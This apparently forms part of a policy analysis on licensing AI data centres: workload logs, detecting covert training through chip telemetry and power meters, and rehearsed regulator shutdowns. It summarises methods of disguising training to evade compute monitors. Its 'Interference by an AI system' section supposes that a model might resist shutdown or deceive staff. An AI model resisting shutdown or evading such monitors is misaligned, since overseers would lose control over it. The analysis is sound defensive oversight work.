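With monthly reports, a 10^26 FLOP run would finish on day 29, before the regulator had heard of it. With weekly reports, the regulator could stop the run after eight and a half days, but it would already have used 2.9×10^25 FLOP, more than Belfield's figure for GPT-4. With daily reports, the regulator could stop it after two and a half days and 8.6×10^24 FLOP. That is just below 10^25 FLOP, the threshold suggested earlier for requiring developers to declare a run, so daily reports look like the minimum frequency.

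A fixed reporting interval will go out of date as sites grow. A site ten times larger could do 8.6×10^25 FLOP in the same two and a half days. The license should therefore require a report every day and whenever a job has used another 10^24 FLOP. A job on the whole example site would then trigger a report every 7 hours, and a job on 60,000 chips would trigger one every 12 hours. Software can send these reports automatically.

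Even hourly reports would miss some jobs. A developer can make a finished model more dangerous with far less computation than training it took, perhaps within a day. For such jobs, the regulator has to rely on declarations made before the work starts and on inspectors at the site.

### Telling training from inference

The simplest evidence is how a hall's power use varies over a week. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) reports that training typically keeps thousands of chips near their rated power for days or months, while inference rises and falls with the number of people using the service. If a hall reported as serving a chatbot draws the same power at four in the morning as at noon, the operator should be asked why, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as a customer processing millions of documents overnight.

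#### Chip counters

Chips also report their own power draw, temperature, memory use and similar readings. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. None of the readings reveals the model or the data. Their classifier used the readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy.

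They then ran five rounds in which they invented ways to disguise training and retrained the classifier to recognize them. It caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that used several chips together, even when it had not been trained on that disguise. It did worst on single chips, where it caught 43 to 87 percent of new disguises from evaders who had studied an earlier version of it. The multi-chip result is more relevant to the example site because large runs need many chips, but the tests used no more than eight at once.

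The classifier also mistook about 3 percent of legitimate inference work for training. At that rate, it would flag about 900 of the 30,000 inference chips at any moment. The regulator should ignore brief, scattered alarms and look for thousands of chips that stay flagged together for hours.

The bigger problem is who controls the counters. An operator can use them to check a tenant that rents only computing time, because such a tenant cannot alter the readings. But a tenant that runs its own software on the machines might forge the readings, and so might an operator trying to deceive the regulator. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold against such an operator only if the hardware prevents tampering. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could produce trustworthy reports, but concludes that protecting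 them from well-resourced attackers needs more research.

#### Probes on the power supply

Instead of reading the counters, an inspector can clamp a sensor around a chip's power cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) did this with one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models that their classifier had not seen. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power during the optimizer update, when the chip changes the model's weights.

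They also tried four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. The most effective mixed long stretches of inference with short updates to a small add-on to the model (low-rank adaptation). The classifier caught this disguise 48 to 88 percent of the time, and at least 98 percent of the time after they added a rule to detect the dip.

A classifier of this kind needs examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded only permitted work on an H200 and flagged anything that looked different. His monitor found all 188 episodes of training that he had hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate per chip, inspectors with probes on 300 chips would get about 34 false alarms an hour.

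An operator could defeat this monitor by running some training while inspectors record the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed every sample of one kind of disguised training. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so inspectors would not have known that anything was wrong. Inspectors should therefore choose the jobs for these recordings themselves and watch the operator run them.

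#### Meters on a whole hall

One power meter can cover a whole hall, whereas putting a probe on every chip would be impractical. In each step of a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results, so their combined power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm even when it drifts. The software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

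The meter has to take at least two readings a second. With one reading a second, the method found only a third of runs. An ordinary utility meter, which may record once every 15 minutes, would be far too slow.

The operator's best disguise, varying the amount of work in each step, hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still caught 87 percent of the disguised runs. The disguise also made learning less efficient, so a small test model needed 93 percent more computation to reach the same quality. If that held for large models, an operator using the 30,000 inference chips to match an ordinary 10^26 FLOP run would need 186 days instead of 96. Even an imperfect meter, by forcing the operator to disguise the run, would then give the regulator three more months to find it by other means.

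These results come from simulated power data, so the regulator should test the method at a real site before relying on it. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that permitted training would trigger the detector, and that inference done in regular batches might too. A meter on the whole example site would therefore detect the 60,000-chip tenant's lawful run and give the regulator no new information. The license should require a separate meter for each hall where the operator declares only inference. If batteries smooth the hall's power draw, the meter must be between the batteries and the chips.

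#### Network limits

In inference halls, making large training runs impractical may be easier than detecting them. Scher and Thiergart think a promising approach is to connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links out of it. The slow links would be enough for inference, because text needs little bandwidth, but chips training one model together have to exchange far more data.

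A group producing 100,000 words a second at four bytes each would need 0.4 megabytes a second for its output. At that speed, sending one full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model, about 2 terabytes, would take 58 days. A real limit would have to be looser, since some customers want images or video and the operator has to load new models. Even at ten times the speed, sending the updates once would take almost six days.

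### Why power cannot measure total computation

Inspectors cannot reliably check the log's computation figures against the electricity bill, because the energy needed for one operation varies too much. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured it on Nvidia A100s, an older chip. The number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5 between 8-bit and 32-bit numbers. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of almost two, with zeros using the least energy.

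A dishonest operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else. In one experiment, two runs used the same energy, but one of them hid extra operations equal to 41 percent of what the chip could do in that time. In theory the figure could reach 116 percent. It can exceed 100 because the hidden work used 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers in the declared work.

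The theoretical limit fell to 5.9 percent when Kimpson and colleagues assumed that the verifier could repeat the declared work, knew the chip's clock speed and could rule out the least demanding kinds of hidden work. If that limit applied to the whole example site, the operator could still hide 5×10^23 operations a day, which every 39 days would match the total used to train GPT-4. This figure somewhat overstates the danger, because low-precision operations are less useful for training. But the result shows why the log needs to include the number format and the clock speed. Without the clock speed, repeating the declared work barely improved the estimate.

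### Reinforcement learning

Rules that treat training and inference differently are hard to apply to reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a problem. A program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favor the better ones. Writing the answers is the same computation as inference and can occupy most of the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction may become an unreliable basis for rules as training and inference converge.

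Suppose the tenant with 60,000 chips uses 45,000 to write answers and 15,000 to adjust the weights, all at 40 percent of peak speed. The run takes 193 days to reach 10^26 FLOP if only the adjusting counts, and 48 days if both count. The tenant could honestly report either figure unless the license defines which work is part of the job.

Classifiers may not settle this either. Rahman and Tajdari list supervised training, distributed training and fine-tuning among their undisguised runs, but not reinforcement learning. An undisguised reinforcement learning job, with long stretches of inference and short updates, also resembles the disguise that Gargiulo and Kulp found hardest to detect. The reported accuracy figures may therefore be too optimistic for reinforcement learning.

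The log should treat all chips that produce data for a weight update as part of the same job, and count all their computation. Network traffic can help confirm this, because the chips that update the weights must repeatedly send new versions to the chips that generate the answers. That traffic would stand out in a hall that is supposedly used only to serve customers. Shavit's transcripts would also help, since they could show what share of a run used reinforcement learning.

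This definition is awkward to apply when a company saves its chatbot's conversations and trains on them months later. Counting all that inference as training would make nearly every chatbot part of a training run, so the license should count only answers that the developer generated in order to train a model. A developer could still lie about why it generated the answers, and the log would not show this.

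### Where to keep the log

If operators sent complete logs to the regulator, the regulator could search them together and notice a customer running suspicious jobs at several sites. It would also hold detailed information about the country's AI industry. Keeping the logs on site avoids concentrating that information, but gives a dishonest operator time to edit them before inspectors arrive.

It would be better to keep the full log on site and send the regulator a short summary. For each job on more than 1,000 chips, the summary would give the job number, the number of chips, the computation so far and whether the job changes any weights. It would also give the number of chip-hours the operator cannot explain. Each large tenant would have one code at every site, and the regulator would keep the list of names on a separate system.

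With each summary, the operator would send a hash of the full log, so that inspectors could detect later changes. The operator could still make false entries, but would have to do so the same day, before learning which jobs the inspectors would ask about. A second, encrypted copy of the log at another location would protect against fire and against deliberate destruction disguised as an accident.

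Storage costs need not limit how long the operator keeps the log. Recording nine counters a second for 100,000 chips, at four bytes each, produces about 310 gigabytes a day. Checkpoints take much more space. Saving one every hour during a 29-day run of a trillion-parameter model would fill about 10 petabytes. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, storing them would cost roughly $195,000 a month.

Different records should have different retention periods:

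- **Job entries:** three years after the job ends, because investigators may need to trace a model long after its release.
- **Chip counters and meter readings:** one year, so that each year's four inspections can draw on them.
- **Training transcripts and hourly checkpoints:** 90 days after the run ends. The tenant would then keep the transcript and one checkpoint a week for another year.
- **High-speed recordings from power probes:** seven days, unless inspectors need them as evidence.

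A halt order or an open investigation would suspend all deletion. These retention periods are judgments, and a drafter could reasonably choose others. The seven-year period in California's SB 1047 seems long for information this sensitive.

### Customers and spies

Some customers will object that the log reveals their business even if nobody reads their data. A rival who learned that a company had put 60,000 chips on one job for 48 days could guess the size of its next model and when it would finish. Anonymous reports, which Belfield favors, give weak protection when only a few companies can afford a job that large, so the regulator should treat every summary as a trade secret.

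The log poses less risk to people who use a tenant's chatbot, because it would record that the chatbot ran on certain chips, but not who used it or what they asked. Still, O'Gara and colleagues warn that careless design could give governments a new means of surveillance. To prevent this, the statute should bar other agencies from using the log for unrelated purposes, such as tax or immigration enforcement, and require the regulator to record every search its staff make.

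The detailed measurements are sensitive. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used signals like these to recover a model's design, and even its weights. But Gargiulo and Kulp's own classifier worked almost as well when they kept only one in every 256 measurements. Inspectors can therefore store only a fraction of the measurements, which is another reason to delete the full recordings quickly.

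Foreign spies would value the log too. In November 2024, American officials said that hackers affiliated with China had stolen customer call records from several telecommunications companies. Call records show who called whom and when, though not what was said, and a workload log would give a similar picture of AI development. A saboteur or thief could also use the log to find which racks held a valuable model.

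Inspectors should copy serial numbers, network patterns and checkpoint locations only when they need them as evidence, and the summaries should leave them out. A spy who broke into the regulator's systems would then get job sizes and codes, which is still a loss, but would not learn where to find the weights. A spy who broke into the operator's systems would get much more, but the operator already needs most of this information to run the site and bill its customers, so the license adds less to that risk than the length of the log suggests.

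## Planning and rehearsing the shutdown

A good workload log lets a director identify the job that has to stop. Staff at the site then have to stop it quickly, without destroying evidence or cutting off service to a hospital. Nuclear regulators settle similar shutdown rules before a plant opens. Every American reactor license includes technical specifications, which list the conditions a plant must meet while it runs, what operators must do when it no longer meets one, and how quickly they must do it.

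### Reactor technical specifications

The NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse pressurized-water reactors match the time limit to the fault. If one control rod is out of line with its group, operators have an hour to check that they could still shut the reactor down safely, two hours to reduce power to 75 percent and five days to redo the safety analysis. If they miss one of these limits, they have six hours to stop the chain reaction.

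A general rule applies when the specifications provide no remedy for a fault or operators can't carry it out. They must start acting within one hour and then bring the reactor to three states in turn:

- **Hot standby within 7 hours.** The chain reaction has stopped, but the cooling water is still at about 350°F or more.
- **Hot shutdown within 13 hours.** The water is between about 200°F and 350°F.
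- **Cold shutdown within 37 hours.** The water is at 200°F or less.

All these time limits start at the same moment, and operators can stop the shutdown if they fix the fault before it is complete. More dangerous conditions have shorter limits. If the reactor core exceeds a safety limit, operators have one hour to reach hot standby, and automatic systems can drop the control rods into the core within seconds.

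A nuclear plant's full shutdown sequence takes a day and a half, largely because the fuel keeps producing heat after the reaction stops and thick steel has to cool gradually. Chips have neither problem, so an AI site can shut down much faster. The plant's specifications require a shutdown without an order from the regulator, and drafters should copy that feature. The regulator doesn't have to find out about the fault, establish grounds for a halt or defend them at a hearing, because the operator agreed to shut down for such faults when it took the license.

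For the example site, the specifications could cover faults that would make a halt order hard to carry out:

| Fault | What the operator must do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on duty can carry out a halt order | Bring in a deputy | 1 hour |
| Both lines to the regulator fail | Restore one of them | 4 hours |
| The log can't explain a job on more than 1,000 chips | Identify the job | 12 hours |
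| One of a hall's two shutdown methods fails | Repair it | 7 days |
| Both of a hall's shutdown methods fail | Repair one of them | 1 hour |

An operator that missed a limit would have one more hour to stop every job using more than 1,000 chips in the affected halls. The limits are proposals, and the regulator should revise them once it knows how often such faults occur.

The two shutdown methods would be the scheduling software, which can end a job, and the circuit breakers that feed the racks. They have to be independent. Under the NRC's definition, a safety system counts as working only if the power, cooling and controls it depends on are also working. A breaker that staff can open only through the site's main computer network would therefore not count as a second method.

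When nuclear engineers calculate whether a reactor can shut down, they assume that the most effective control rod is stuck outside the core. At an AI site, the most effective shutdown tool is probably the scheduler, so the procedure should still work if the scheduler doesn't respond.

### Shutting down cell phone service

A data center operator will often act on a message from outside and has to know that it is genuine, whereas reactor operators mostly act on their own instruments. The US government faced this problem with cell phone networks. After bombs exploded on London's transport system in July 2005, American authorities cut cellular service in four tunnels into or out of Manhattan without warning the wireless companies or the public. *Termination of Cellular Networks During Emergency Situations*, by the President's telecommunications advisory committee (NSTAC), says this created disorder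 when people most needed to communicate.

In March 2006 the government adopted Standard Operating Procedure 303 for such shutdowns, which can cover anything from one tunnel to a metropolitan area. A state's homeland security advisor, the advisor's designee or the Department of Homeland Security's operations center decides whether to shut down service. The National Coordinating Center, a federal body, then authenticates the request, asks the requester questions to determine whether a shutdown is necessary, and notifies the companies. It uses a similar process to restore service.

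The companies therefore have to recognize only one caller, instead of officials from fifty states. An AI regulator should have a duty desk that does the same job around the clock. Before sending an order, its staff would ask the director which jobs the order covers and which services depend on those jobs. The operator would check that the order was genuine, but would not decide whether the director had good grounds.

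The redacted text of DHS's *NCC Standard Operating Procedure (SOP) 303* also provides for officials to track the restoration of service and to review the procedure every year and after each use. An AI license should require a review after each use too, because it is an easy way to learn from mistakes.

#### The case over secrecy

The government did not publish Procedure 303 when it adopted it. In August 2011, officials of BART, San Francisco's regional transit system, cut cellular service in four stations for three hours during a protest over a police shooting. In July 2012, EPIC, a privacy group, asked the Department of Homeland Security for a copy of the procedure, and the department replied that it couldn't find any such record. EPIC sued and won in a district court in November 2013.

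The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling in February 2015. The government had argued that publication would help bombers and let people impersonate the officials who verify a shutdown or restart, according to the summary in the Department of Justice's *Elec. Privacy Info. Center v. DHS* (2015). The court held that DHS could withhold much, if not all, of the document. That July, DHS released a new version containing some information it had withheld, and the Supreme Court declined to hear EPIC's appeal in January 2016.

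An AI regulator should publish who may order a shutdown, what questions they must answer, the steps and time limits, the criteria for excepted services and the rules for restart. Hundreds of employees and contractors will have seen the procedure, so its safety can't depend on keeping it secret. Because the worry about impostors is reasonable, the regulator can withhold passwords, encryption keys, contact details and maps of the breakers.

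### A timed sequence for the example site

Suppose the director orders the operator to suspend the training run on the tenant's 60,000 chips, while the other 40,000 chips keep running. The operator could have four hours to reach the safe state, with a separate deadline for each step:

| Minutes after the order arrives | Step | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | Authenticate the order | Operator's security officer and regulator's duty desk |
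| 10–12 | Refuse new jobs from the tenant and suspend all deletion of records | Operator |
| 12–15 | Isolate the job from outside networks | Operator |
| 15–25 | Save a checkpoint | Tenant |
| 25–30 | Stop training | Tenant, or operator if the tenant fails |
| 30–90 | Move excepted services away from the affected racks | Operator and affected tenants |
| 90–120 | Cut power to the chips | Operator |
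| 120–210 | Copy and hash the weights and logs | Operator, with the tenant's help |
| 210–240 | Confirm the safe state to the regulator | Operator |

Most of these times are assumptions about how fast trained people can work, and none comes from a test at an AI site. The regulator should replace them with measurements after the first few drills.

Saving a 14-terabyte checkpoint would take 2 minutes and 20 seconds on a storage system that writes 100 gigabytes a second. That speed is a cautious assumption, since Meta reported a sustained 2 terabytes a second for the storage it used to train Llama 3. Hashing the checkpoint at an assumed 10 gigabytes a second would take about 23 minutes.

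Stopping a run is also routine. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, or about one every three hours. Engineers at large sites are therefore used to restarting from checkpoints, though less so at a regulator's request, with someone checking that nothing has disappeared.

The most important deadline is minute 30, when training stops. In the 30 minutes after the order arrives, the run would do another 4×10^22 FLOP, about 0.2 percent of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. If the later steps took six hours instead of three and a half, the model would be no more capable.

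#### Isolating the job first

The operator should isolate the job before the tenant hears about the order. Otherwise, the tenant could use the ten minutes set aside for the checkpoint to send its model abroad. A 25-gigabit-per-second link can carry 1.9 terabytes in that time, nearly all the weights of a trillion-parameter model, and many sites have much faster links.

If the operator cut every connection, the tenant's engineers, who probably work somewhere else, couldn't reach the machines to stop the job. The operator could leave them one monitored connection limited to 1 megabit per second. That is enough for typing commands, but sending 2 terabytes through it would take six months.

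#### Cutting the power

After the job has stopped, the operator cuts power to the racks so that nobody can quietly restart it with a software command. Staff should open the breakers between the backup supply and the racks, lock them and record who holds the keys. Opening only the main connection to the utility might leave the racks powered for a day or more, because batteries and generators take over when the grid supply fails. The cooling pumps can stay on until the equipment is cool.

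Cutting power also erases the chips' memory, which may be the only record of what they were doing. The 60,000 chips hold 4.8 petabytes, and copying all of it at 100 gigabytes a second would take 13 hours. Copying the memory of a random sample of 600 chips would take eight minutes. The tenant should therefore pause the job, and end it only after the operator has copied the memory of chips the regulator chose.

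#### Confirming the halt

The operator's confirmation should include the time of each step, the hash of each preserved file, the lock numbers and the power readings for the affected halls. The tenant's chips draw 42 MW when busy, so a false report would be easy to detect with a separate meter on those halls. Scher and Thiergart suggest using security cameras to make sure that declared chips stay in a data center, and the same cameras could watch the locked breakers.

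The checkpoint is harder to confirm because the operator can't decrypt it. Within a week of the halt, the tenant should load the checkpoint on a few isolated chips while an inspector watches.

#### A faster version

The director should be able to mark an order "immediate" when four hours would be too long, for example if the tenant is resisting the order or a model is attacking other computers. Staff would then skip the checkpoint and the memory sample, and cut both the network and the power within five minutes of authenticating the order.

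This would set the tenant back by at most an hour of training, worth $120,000 in rent, if it saves a checkpoint every hour. The main danger is to any excepted service on the same racks, because nobody would have time to move it. The license should therefore forbid the operator to put excepted services on racks used for large training runs. Staff would then have little to move in an ordinary halt, and the hour in the table would mostly be a margin for mistakes.

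### Effects on the power grid

Power plants have to match demand from moment to moment. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing electricity, generators produce too much and the grid's frequency rises. Voltage also rises quickly because less power is flowing through the lines, according to Modern Power Systems' account of a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Grid operators respond by reducing generation, but Power Magazine points out that plants already at their minimum output can't go any lower.

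The largest such event on record at PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states and the District of Columbia, happened on July 22, 2026. At 7:56 that morning, a fault on a 230-kilovolt line in the utility Dominion's service area led about 3,800 MW of load to switch to backup power, according to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). The data centers switched without being ordered to, probably because their equipment is too sensitive to brief changes in voltage.

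PJM brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes; NERC allows 30. It had also handled sudden transfers of about 1,500 MW in July 2024 and February 2025. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, which examined the 2024 event, warns grid planners that data centers can drop large amounts of load at once even when the grid's own protection works normally.

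Stopping the tenant's job at the example site would remove about 36 MW, or 1 percent of the load that PJM lost in July, assuming an idle H100 still draws 100 W. Most of that drop would come when training stopped, an hour or more before anyone opened a breaker. The operator should call its utility before minute 25 but doesn't need to slow the shutdown.

If each site draws 100 MW, halting 38 of them at once would match the July event. The regulator should agree on a plan with grid operators beforehand, perhaps to halt sites in groups totaling no more than 1,000 MW, ten minutes apart. The ten-minute gap is a guess based on PJM's nine-minute recovery. The last of the four groups would begin shutting down half an hour after the first, which seems acceptable unless a model is actively spreading between sites.

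Texas already requires large electricity customers to prepare for sudden power cuts. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, applies to customers with a demand of at least 75 MW at one site. Those that connect after 2025 need equipment that lets the utility curtail their power when the grid operator orders emergency cuts. The example site's chips draw 70 MW, so the law would cover the site if cooling and other equipment added 5 MW.

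Texas Senate Bill 6 shows that a government can require shutdown equipment as a condition of connecting to the grid, and an AI regulator could ask utilities how well the equipment works. But a site could switch to its own generators and keep computing, so complying with the law would not satisfy an AI halt order.

### Which services stay on

The operator can't decide during an emergency which customers deserve an exception, because it would have a commercial reason to exempt them all and may not know what they use its chips for. In the tunnels in 2005, the authorities cut off emergency calls along with everything else. An AI license should list exempt services, and the regulator should approve the list in advance and review it every year.

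Fire detection, cooling, door locks, cameras and power meters have to stay on in any shutdown, as do the storage systems that hold the weights and logs. These exceptions are simple to make because none of these systems needs AI chips.

It is harder to decide which customer services belong on the list. A reasonable test is whether losing the service could endanger someone's life, or interrupt power, water, communications or payments, before the customer could switch to something else. An ambulance service that uses a model to route emergency calls might qualify, but a company that uses the same model to answer complaints would not, however much money it lost. Customers that qualify should have to keep a tested substitute at another site, and the regulator should remove them from the list once the substitute is good enough.

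The list matters mainly when the director shuts down the whole site. If the order covers only the tenant's training run, the 30,000 chips used for chatbots and other inference keep running anyway.

A dishonest operator could use the exception to hide forbidden work, so the license should cap excepted services at, say, 5,000 chips. If the operator secretly used all 5,000 chips to train a model at 40 percent of peak speed, repeating GPT-4's training would take 116 days. The license should also ban any job on these chips that changes a model's weights, and the halls housing them would need the same separate meters as other inference halls.

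The worst case is an excepted service that depends on the dangerous model itself. If an older version or another company's model can do the work, the customer should switch to it, even if the answers are worse. If nothing else can, the director has to weigh the danger to the customer's users of losing the model against the danger of leaving it running, and should explain the decision in the order. The director might, for example, let an ambulance service keep using the model for 24 hours with the model's tools and internet access disabled.

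### Who can authorize a restart

The site can restart a halted job only after the regulator lifts the order, a hearing officer or court overturns it, or it expires. The operator's own view that the danger has passed isn't enough. The operator should authenticate any message ending the order as carefully as the original order. In the Procedure 303 case, the government feared that impostors might switch networks back on as well as off.

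If the regulator lifts the order because the operator and tenant have met its conditions, they should show that:

- the checkpoint still has the hash that staff recorded at the shutdown, or the tenant has declared every change;
- the locks on the breakers are intact, or the log explains who opened them and why;
- both shutdown methods work in every hall that will restart;
- the log has no unexplained jobs since the order.

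Similarly, nuclear reactor operators generally can't return a plant to a higher state of operation until it meets the conditions for that state and its required tests are up to date. The plant's technical specifications allow exceptions, some after a risk assessment.

They also let operators turn on faulty equipment under close control solely to test it. An AI license needs the same exception, because evaluators have to run a model to check whether the tenant has fixed it. Eight servers with a total of 64 H100s have about 5 terabytes of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model. Evaluators could run the model on those servers, with no outside connection, while the other chips stayed off.

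Once an order expires or is overturned, the government no longer has a right to keep the job stopped. The operator should still test the breakers for its own safety, but the regulator shouldn't be able to demand evidence about the model. The order should state its expiry time, so the operator can restart then even if it can't reach the duty desk.

The physical restart may be slow. After the 2024 grid event in Virginia, many data centers had to switch from backup power to the grid by hand, and their load stayed off the grid for hours, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. The example site's operator should agree with its utility on when to add load. The operator could restart 1,000 chips first, confirm that the checkpoint loads, and then add 10,000 chips at a time.

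### How often to rehearse

As of early December 2026, no operator or regulator appears to have published the results of a shutdown drill at a large AI site. The nearest evidence comes from events that tested only part of the procedure. Backup power has taken over without warning during grid faults, and developers stopped one kind of work while continuing others during the company pauses of 2026. Nobody in either case had to authenticate a government order, stop an unwilling tenant and preserve evidence by a deadline.

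The first full drill should take place before the site opens, when the operator has no customers to disappoint and still needs its license. After that, a reasonable schedule would be:

| Drill | How often | Estimated cost in rent |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate a test order | Monthly, without warning | None |
| Halt one hall of 10,000 chips for 30 minutes | Every three months | $10,000 |
| Complete the whole sequence on a 60,000-chip job | Yearly | $480,000 |

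Together these would cost about $520,000 a year, or 0.03 percent of the $1.75 billion the site could earn. The true cost is somewhat higher, because large jobs take time to get back to full speed. The operator can reduce this cost by scheduling the yearly drill for a time when the chips would have to stop for maintenance anyway.

The NRC lets plants test some safety systems in stages, as long as the tests overlap and together cover the whole response. An AI operator could likewise test how it authenticates orders one month and the breakers another. The overlap matters because procedures often fail when one team hands over to the next. For example, a security officer may authenticate an order and then find that the night shift has no password for the scheduler. Only the yearly drill would test every handover under time pressure, so staged tests shouldn't replace it.

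Operators will sometimes miss a drill for good reasons. Nuclear reactor operators may exceed a test interval by 25 percent, or about three weeks for a quarterly test. If they discover that they have missed a test, they may get up to another full interval to complete it, provided they reasonably expect the equipment to pass and they assess the risk of any delay beyond 24 hours. The 25 percent margin would suit an AI site, but seven days to make up a missed drill would be better than another three months while nobody has a record of how reliable these shutdown procedures are.

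Staff can also mistake a drill for a real emergency. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency did so and sent the whole state a warning of an incoming missile, which the agency took 38 minutes to correct. To avoid a similar mistake, each test order should carry a code that identifies it as a drill when the security officer authenticates it. Staff would act as if the order were real for the first ten minutes, and the code would determine how far they went after that.

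An inspector should watch the quarterly and yearly drills and record the time of each step. If a job isn't stopped within the 30-minute deadline, the operator should repeat the drill within a month. The regulator should publish average times for the industry, without naming sites, so that people drafting license conditions elsewhere can use measured times instead of guesses.

### Attacks on the shutdown channel

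A system that can stop any large AI site in the country would attract attackers. A rival company might fake an order to delay a competitor's model, and a hostile government might try to halt dozens of sites at once. Attackers have targeted safety equipment before. In 2017, hackers broke into the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant with malware, known as Triton, that could have disabled the plant's emergency shutdown.

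The best protection is a channel that can carry messages but cannot switch anything off. The regulator would send a digitally signed order, and staff at the site would carry it out. A hacker who broke into the regulator's network could then send a false message but could not cut the power. This procedure is slower than a remote switch and requires competent staff on site at night. A ten-minute delay for authentication seems acceptable if it avoids creating a remote switch that a foreign government could use.

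Before acting on the message, the security officer should call the duty desk on a number that both sides registered in advance, and a second official should confirm the order. Sites with more than 50,000 H100-equivalents would also have resident inspectors, who could confirm an order in person if the telephone network were down.

The operator also needs a rule for when it can't reach anyone to confirm an order. Ignoring every unconfirmed order would let an attacker block a real halt by jamming the telephones, while obeying every one would let a forger close the site. A sensible compromise is to take the steps that are easy to reverse, which are to refuse new jobs, isolate the named job from outside networks and have the tenant save a checkpoint, but leave the job running. If nobody confirmed the order within an hour, the operator would send someone to find an inspector or another official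 in person and keep the job isolated in the meantime.

A false order would then do limited damage. Isolating a training run for a few hours does little harm, because its data is usually already on site. A forger who also got through authentication could do more by stopping the tenant's job. A four-hour stop would waste $480,000 in rent, which is no more than the yearly drill costs.

Simultaneous false orders would be worse than a single one because of their effect on the grid. An operator can't see what is happening at other sites, so the duty desk should tell every caller how many orders it has issued that day. If 38 operators called about orders the desk never sent, its staff would know within minutes that someone was attacking the system.

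### Interference by an AI system

The model itself might also try to prevent the shutdown. It could be running on the same machines that staff use to stop it, and models being tested have already broken out of an isolated environment. Nobody knows how likely a future model would be to resist a shutdown, or how effectively it could. A drafter should plan for the possibility without assuming that every model will try.

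The shutdown should be kept out of the model's reach. AI systems should have no access to the shutdown controls, the regulator's messages or the records of drills, and no part in authenticating an order. Staff should be able to complete the shutdown by hand, using breakers that have no network connection, even if every computer on the site is displaying false information. They should also confirm the result with meters and visual checks. Because a model that can write software is more likely to interfere with a scheduler than with a padlock, planning for the best tool to fail is most useful here.

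Staff are also a weak point, because a capable model might deceive or persuade them. They should follow the written sequence and accept changes only from someone whose identity they have confirmed. No single employee should be able to cancel a shutdown that has started.

These measures work only while the model is confined to the site. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracing a rogue system through its internet address to find the hardware it runs on, but warn that this could be very difficult or effectively impossible. The operator should therefore preserve its network records from before the halt, which may show whether a copy left the site and where it went. If they show that one did leave, the regulator will have to send its next order to a different site, whose operator may not have heard of the model before.

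## Making the operator comply

If the 30-minute deadline passes and the tenant's 60,000 chips are still training, the operator may have a jammed breaker, believe the order is unlawful, or have decided that disobeying is worth the consequences. Whatever the reason, the regulator's first job is to stop the training, because the draft suspension clause lets a company dispute an order only while obeying it. Every hour of delay adds 8.6×10^22 FLOP to the run, and every day adds a tenth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4's training compute.

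The table ranks six means from fastest to slowest at a site without its own generators. The times are estimates.

| Means | Time to stop the job | Harm to other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Personal liability of officers | No delay, if the threat works | None |
| Disconnection by the utility | Minutes (days if the site has generators) | Whole site loses grid power |
| Court order, with marshals opening the breakers | Hours | Small |
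| Chips that need renewed permission (not yet available) | Up to a day, with daily permissions | Small, if the workload log is accurate |
| Daily fines | Days or weeks, if the company gives in | None |
| Revoking the license | Months | All tenants lose the site |

### What $20 million a day is worth

The AI Kill Switch Act relies mainly on fines. Under the U.S. Congress text, a company could be fined up to $20 million a day for breaching an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other breaches, such as failing to maintain a way to shut its system down.

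The firmest figure to compare this with is Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026, which was $16.96 billion according to the securities filing described in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That is $184 million a day, so the maximum fine would take about 11 percent of it. Other figures give different answers:

| Company and measure | Revenue per day | $20 million as a share |
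|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, third-quarter revenue | $184 million | 11% |
| Anthropic, run rate on October 31 | $222 million | 9% |
| OpenAI, third-quarter revenue | $109 million | 18% |
| OpenAI, annualized revenue in late September | $192 million | 10% |
| OpenAI, annualized revenue at the end of November | $137 million | 15% |

Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion also comes from a filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), but a run rate projects recent sales over a whole year. The OpenAI figures are less reliable because they all come from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives the quarterly figure and warns that the two companies have historically calculated revenue differently.

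Reports of OpenAI's annualized revenue also conflict. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, put it near $70 billion in late September. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that it was $50 billion at the end of November and roughly the same two months earlier. A statute should therefore use audited revenue, which is harder to dispute.

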